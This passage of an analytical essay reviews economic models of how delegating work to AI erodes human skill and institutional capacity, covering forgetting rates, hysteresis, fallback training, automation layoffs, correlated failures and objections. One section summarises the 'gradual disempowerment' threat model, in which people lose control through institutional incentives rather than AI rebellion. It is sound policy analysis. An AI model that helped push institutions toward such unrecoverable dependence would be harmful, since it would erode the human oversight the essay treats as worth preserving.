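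The paper also calls the loss practically irreversible, and suggests that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The first equation supports a milder conclusion. If people stop delegating altogether, their ability climbs from zero to one half in about 4.6/*α*, roughly twice the 2.1/*α* it takes if they start from one tenth. Whether that means years or centuries depends on the learning rate *α*, and the paper's fitted value comes from national school mathematics scores, which are a poor guide to how quickly claims examiners could be retrained. The second equation shows a more persistent obstacle, which is that people who have stopped delegating will want to start again as long as the AI is better than they are. A rule could prevent that, but it would have to stay in force for the whole recovery.

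The evidence behind the numbers is thin. Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from four studies, including the colonoscopy and Turkish school studies, and fitted one rate to one result each time, which any such model could do. They also matched 15 countries' mathematics scores using the spread of internet access, but many other things changed in those countries' schools over the same two decades. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis from the model. GPT-4 had reached 0.86 on their benchmark measure by March 2023, so if the threshold is real and benchmarks reflect ability at work, heavy users of AI should already be losing skill fast. Benchmarks probably overstate that ability, which makes the prediction hard to test.

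### When withdrawing the AI is not enough

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models something narrower than skill in general: the capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain it by exploring, which means diagnosing problems for themselves, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes. Call the capacity *z* and the amount of exploration *s*, both between 0 and 1. With the numbers Battu uses for illustration,

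d*z*/d*t* = 4*sz*²(1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*)*z*

and AI that supplies finished answers reduces exploration, so that *s* = 0.85 − 0.6*a*, where *a* is the intensity of AI use. The formulas give these long-run results:

| AI use | Capacity the office can sustain | Level below which capacity drains away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | None | Drains away from any level |

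An office that raises its AI use from 0.50 to 0.58 loses some capacity and then stabilizes. At 0.60, its capacity keeps falling. If the office stays there until capacity drops below 0.05, giving up AI completely will not bring the capacity back, because too little remains to build on. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that where a system ends up depends on its history as well as its present conditions. To recover, the office would have to rebuild capacity directly, through apprenticeships or protected practice, until it passed the threshold again.

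With these numbers, withdrawing AI completely rescues an office unless it has lost about 95 percent of its capacity, so the trap is hard to fall into. Partial withdrawal fails much sooner. An office that cuts its AI use only to 0.50 needs at least 0.29 of its capacity left to recover.

In this model, an office can lose too much capacity to recover, even if it gives up AI, because learning depends on *z*². An office with a tenth as much capacity learns only about a hundredth as much from the same practice. If learning depended on *z* instead, an office that gave up AI would recover from any level above zero. The squared term is plausible because recruits learn from experienced colleagues, as California's unemployment agency found. But nobody has measured how steeply learning falls as capacity declines, and Battu does not claim to have calibrated the figures.

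The model also explains why an office might not notice the loss. An office can be very good at its established routine while having little capacity to find a new one, and that lack of capacity matters only when the law or the caseload changes. In Battu's equations, the chance of escaping an outdated routine shrinks roughly exponentially as capacity falls. If an office had a one in ten chance of finding a better routine in a given period, halving its capacity would reduce that chance to about one in a hundred.

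Both models imply that *R* in the option-value example depends on how long the AI has been doing the work. If the system fails in its first month, people return to jobs they still remember how to do. The same failure in the fifth year could cost several times as much, and a one-year trial would not have revealed that higher cost.

### Who pays to keep people in practice

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) uses a two-period model to study whether a far-sighted firm would keep its workers involved in a task so that they can take over if the AI fails. The firm's AI does better work than its employee but fails with probability *p*, leaving the employee to do the task alone. The firm chooses *h*, how much to involve the employee while the AI is working. More involvement lowers current output, since the employee is worse at the task than the AI, but preserves the employee's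 skill for later.

Skill stays level when

*h* = *g*/(*g* + *fp*)

where *g* is the rate at which unused skill erodes and *f* the rate at which involvement builds it. Take *g* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.5, values that appear in several of the paper's illustrations. If the AI fails 30 percent of the time, the firm has to involve the employee at a level of about 0.67. If it fails 10 percent of the time the level is 0.86, and at 1 percent it is 0.98. A more reliable AI gives the employee fewer chances to practise alone, so keeping the skill costs more just as the firm needs it less often. This is an old problem in automation, familiar from aircraft autopilots, and it means that a firm cannot keep a full human fallback cheaply by waiting for better AI.

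A firm whose workers cannot leave will still pay for some of this insurance, and it will concentrate on the least skilled, who have the most to gain. If workers can leave, another employer may get the benefit. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that a competitive firm has no reason to pay for general training, because it must then pay the trained worker more or lose them. Singh and colleagues also find that firms invest less than a firm with a captive workforce would, but only if workers care little about which employer will improve their skills. If workers do care, firms may use training to attract them, and mobility can then increase some kinds of investment. But firms then favour workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, which does little for the weakest.

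In one of the paper's examples, two firms are identical except that the first involves its workers fully and the second doesn't involve them at all. After workers have had a chance to change jobs, the second firm employs some of those the first one trained, and it earns 7.73 per worker while the first earns 7.47. Neither firm would gain by changing its policy.

The model assumes that both firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so it suits large employers with fixed pay scales better than firms that bid for talent. It also suggests that the FAA, as the main employer of American air traffic controllers, gets most of the benefit when it trains one, whereas a call centre that trains an agent may well be helping a competitor. Governments could correct this by spreading the cost of training across an industry.

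### Why competing firms may cut too far

Competition can also lead firms to cut more jobs than is good for their own profits, even when no skills are lost. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that this happens because dismissed workers spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the market. A firm that automates keeps all of its wage savings but bears only its own share of the lost sales.

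In the model, *N* identical firms each choose what fraction of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves *s* and reduces total spending by *ℓ*, and each further job is harder to automate, at a rate *k*. Acting alone, each firm automates the fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. If the firms agreed to maximise their joint profits, they would choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Let the wage be 1 and the cost of AI 0.30, so each automated job saves a firm *s* = 0.70. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and dismissed workers replace 30 percent of their lost pay, so each automated job reduces the firms' total sales by *ℓ* = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With seven firms and *k* = 1, each firm automates 65 percent of its jobs, though their combined profit would be highest at 35 percent. Profits rise by 1.6 percent of the original wage bill, compared with 6.1 percent at that level. Even a firm that knows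 this has no reason to hold back alone, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales and it would miss the saving.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of their income workers spend with the firms that dismiss them. Half is far too high an estimate for most industries. If they spent 1 percent, the same seven firms would automate 69.9 percent of jobs instead of 69.3 percent, and the trap would hardly matter. The argument is therefore more convincing for an economy in which most employers cut jobs at once than for call centres alone. It also assumes that dismissed workers don't recover their lost pay. If they ended up in better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little.

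Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task, 0.30 per job in the example, would fully correct the problem. A basic income or a tax on profits would help people who lost out but would not change each firm's choice. None of this applies directly to a tax or benefits office, because it doesn't sell anything to its former staff.

### When many institutions delegate at once

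The invented benefits agency needs eighteen months to recruit and train 300 examiners, which means local training produces 200 a year. If ten agencies had each let 300 examiners go, and all needed them back because of the same fault in the same AI system, training 3,000 people at that rate would take fifteen years. The agencies could expand training, but the best trainers would be the examiners they dismissed. In the meantime, they would bid against each other for the few trained people left, which would raise pay without increasing the number of examiners.

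Training routes may close well before such a failure. People do not train for an occupation they expect to disappear, and employers do not create junior posts in it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. The expectation that AI will do the work reduces investment in people, which then makes AI more necessary. This is self-created necessity across a whole society, and it is much harder to attribute to anyone, since each student and employer may have made a sensible choice.

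*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how capacity might be lost in software. AI produces plausible code, managers conclude that they need fewer juniors, and the supervised work that turns juniors into experts disappears. The essay synthesizes other research and has no new data on how many junior jobs have been lost. It also notes that Siemens told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that industrial AI could help with a shortage of manufacturing workers, citing more than 400,000 vacancies. About 7.6 million Americans were unemployed the month before. Vacancies and unemployment often coexist because people lack the right skills or live in the wrong place, so Siemens may well have been right. But a shortage of trained people among so many unemployed is partly the result of earlier decisions about training.

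The third change concerns suppliers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a small number of AI models now support applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Buying from different companies gives less protection than it appears to, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. Fixing a model already in use can also disrupt the services that rely on it.

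Suppose each of ten agencies has a 2 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an agency in trouble can almost always borrow staff from the other nine. If all ten use the same model and any failure affects them all at once, there is a 2 percent chance each year that every agency needs help and none can give it. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and an agency that looked only at its own risk would see no difference.

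Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench a useless policy and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. One way to approach it, following the option-value example, is to consider how hard a decision is to reverse. A government can let institutions go ahead and watch the results when reversal is easy, but when it is hard, good evidence may arrive only after the people who could have acted on it have left.

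### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues take the argument much further by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. They give two reasons. The first is that people can vote, choose what to buy, go on strike and protest. The second is that institutions need people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers, whose wages make them customers. That need has protected people's interests even where their formal rights were weak.

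Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI takes over most of this work, people will lose that protection. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their populations. A government that replaces officials with AI also has fewer people who might refuse an unjust order. Companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence both politics and public opinion, so when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others too. All this can happen without any AI rebelling or malfunctioning, because each institution follows its incentives, and those that hold back from using AI lose to those that don't. People might then be unable to recover control, or even to secure the resources they need to live, which is why Kulveit and colleagues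 consider this a possible route to human extinction.

The early steps resemble things that institutions already do. At Commonwealth Bank, the call centre's own employees exposed the mistaken job cuts. A fully automated call centre would have had no employees to do this, a small example of the general claim that replacing workers also removes a check on the decision to replace them.

The later steps are much less certain. Oil revenue has not had the same effect everywhere. Norway, for example, was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Competition is also weaker in some places than the argument requires. A company that keeps too many staff may lose customers, but HMRC has no rival tax office to compete with. States do compete with each other, but over decades, which gives a public that dislikes the result time to object. The paper does not estimate how likely the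 whole sequence is, and its last stage would require AI to replace people in almost every important role.

### The strongest objections

The case for keeping people able to do delegated work depends on four premises:

1. Institutions will sometimes need to take work back from AI.
2. They will not be able to rebuild human capacity quickly when they do.
3. Many of them will be in this position at the same time.
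4. Keeping some capacity costs less than the harm it prevents.

Better AI undermines the claim that institutions will need to take work back. If the chance of failure in the option-value example falls from 0.3 to 0.03, waiting is worthwhile only when rebuilding costs more than 333. At 0.003, rebuilding must cost more than 3,333. At some point no realistic rebuilding cost would justify the delay. An agency whose AI fails could also switch to a different AI, which is quicker than hiring people. Societies have given up many skills, such as navigating by the stars, with little regret.

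This is the most powerful objection, and it probably succeeds for many routine tasks, but it has two limits. First, the expected loss can rise even as failure becomes less likely, because it is the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of rebuilding. If the chance falls from 0.3 to 0.1 while the cost rises from 30 to 120, the expected loss rises from 9 to 12. The second limit would remain even if AI never made a mistake. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once someone has told it what to do. People would still have to choose its goals, give reasons for the results, hear challenges, and change or refuse the system when it no longer served them. A benefits office could apply a rule flawlessly and have nobody left who could explain why the rule exists or whether it is fair. Yao grants that human judgment can be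 biased or corrupt and that human involvement is not good in itself. Making and defending these decisions would take far fewer people than the 1,000 examiners, but they would need to understand the work well enough to argue about it.

AI may also make rebuilding fast. In several of the earlier cases, the scarcest resource was experienced staff's time, and an AI tutor could give every recruit patient, individual teaching at any hour. An AI assistant has already helped new support agents get up to standard faster. In Battu's model, if AI encourages exploration instead of replacing it, more AI increases capacity instead of reducing it. For example, raising exploration from 0.85 to 0.95 lowers from 0.05 to 0.01 the level below which an office cannot recover.

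This objection is strong where the AI still works and the institution wants people back for other reasons, such as a court ruling or a change of policy. It is weaker if the institution is withdrawing the AI because the AI makes mistakes, since a tutor built on the same model might teach recruits the same mistakes. A tutor also can't remove a hiring restriction like GSA's.

Differences between institutions count against the claim that they will all get stuck at once. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual disempowerment argument for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, resist and elect different governments, and countries with different political systems will adopt AI at different speeds. The steady slide that the argument predicts may therefore branch or reverse. Indiana's retreat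 from its new welfare system fits this view. Differences between people also reduce the loss predicted by the enrichment-paradox model. Its basic equations predict 46 to 152 percent more skill loss than the simulation of varied individuals, in which those who use little AI keep their ability.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition removes the institutions that hold back. That is plausible for companies in the same market but less so for counties, courts or tax offices. Dependence on a few suppliers is harder to dismiss, because agencies with different policies may still use the same model. Variety among institutions also protects only if some of them keep enough people to help the others. Two fully staffed agencies, unlike a handful of retired examiners, could provide trainers for eight that have none.

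The remaining objection is that, even if all of this is true, the insurance is too expensive. An agency could instead employ its reserve examiners to help claimants now, or pay out their salaries in benefits. In Singh and colleagues' model, each hour that a worker who is worse than the AI spends practicing makes service worse that day. Suppose the agency in the option-value example keeps a fifth of its team, at a cost of 2 a year, and that this would reduce the cost of rebuilding from 100 to 40. The reserve would save 60 if the system failed, so the agency should let it go if the system's chance of failure is below 2 ÷ 60, or about 3.3 percent a year.

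Giving the reserve regular work lowers the break-even point, and so does sharing it among institutions. If ten agencies split the cost of one team, each would pay 0.2 a year, and the reserve would be worth having at a failure rate of about 0.3 percent. But the team could rescue only one agency at a time, so sharing would be safe only if the agencies did not all depend on the same AI.
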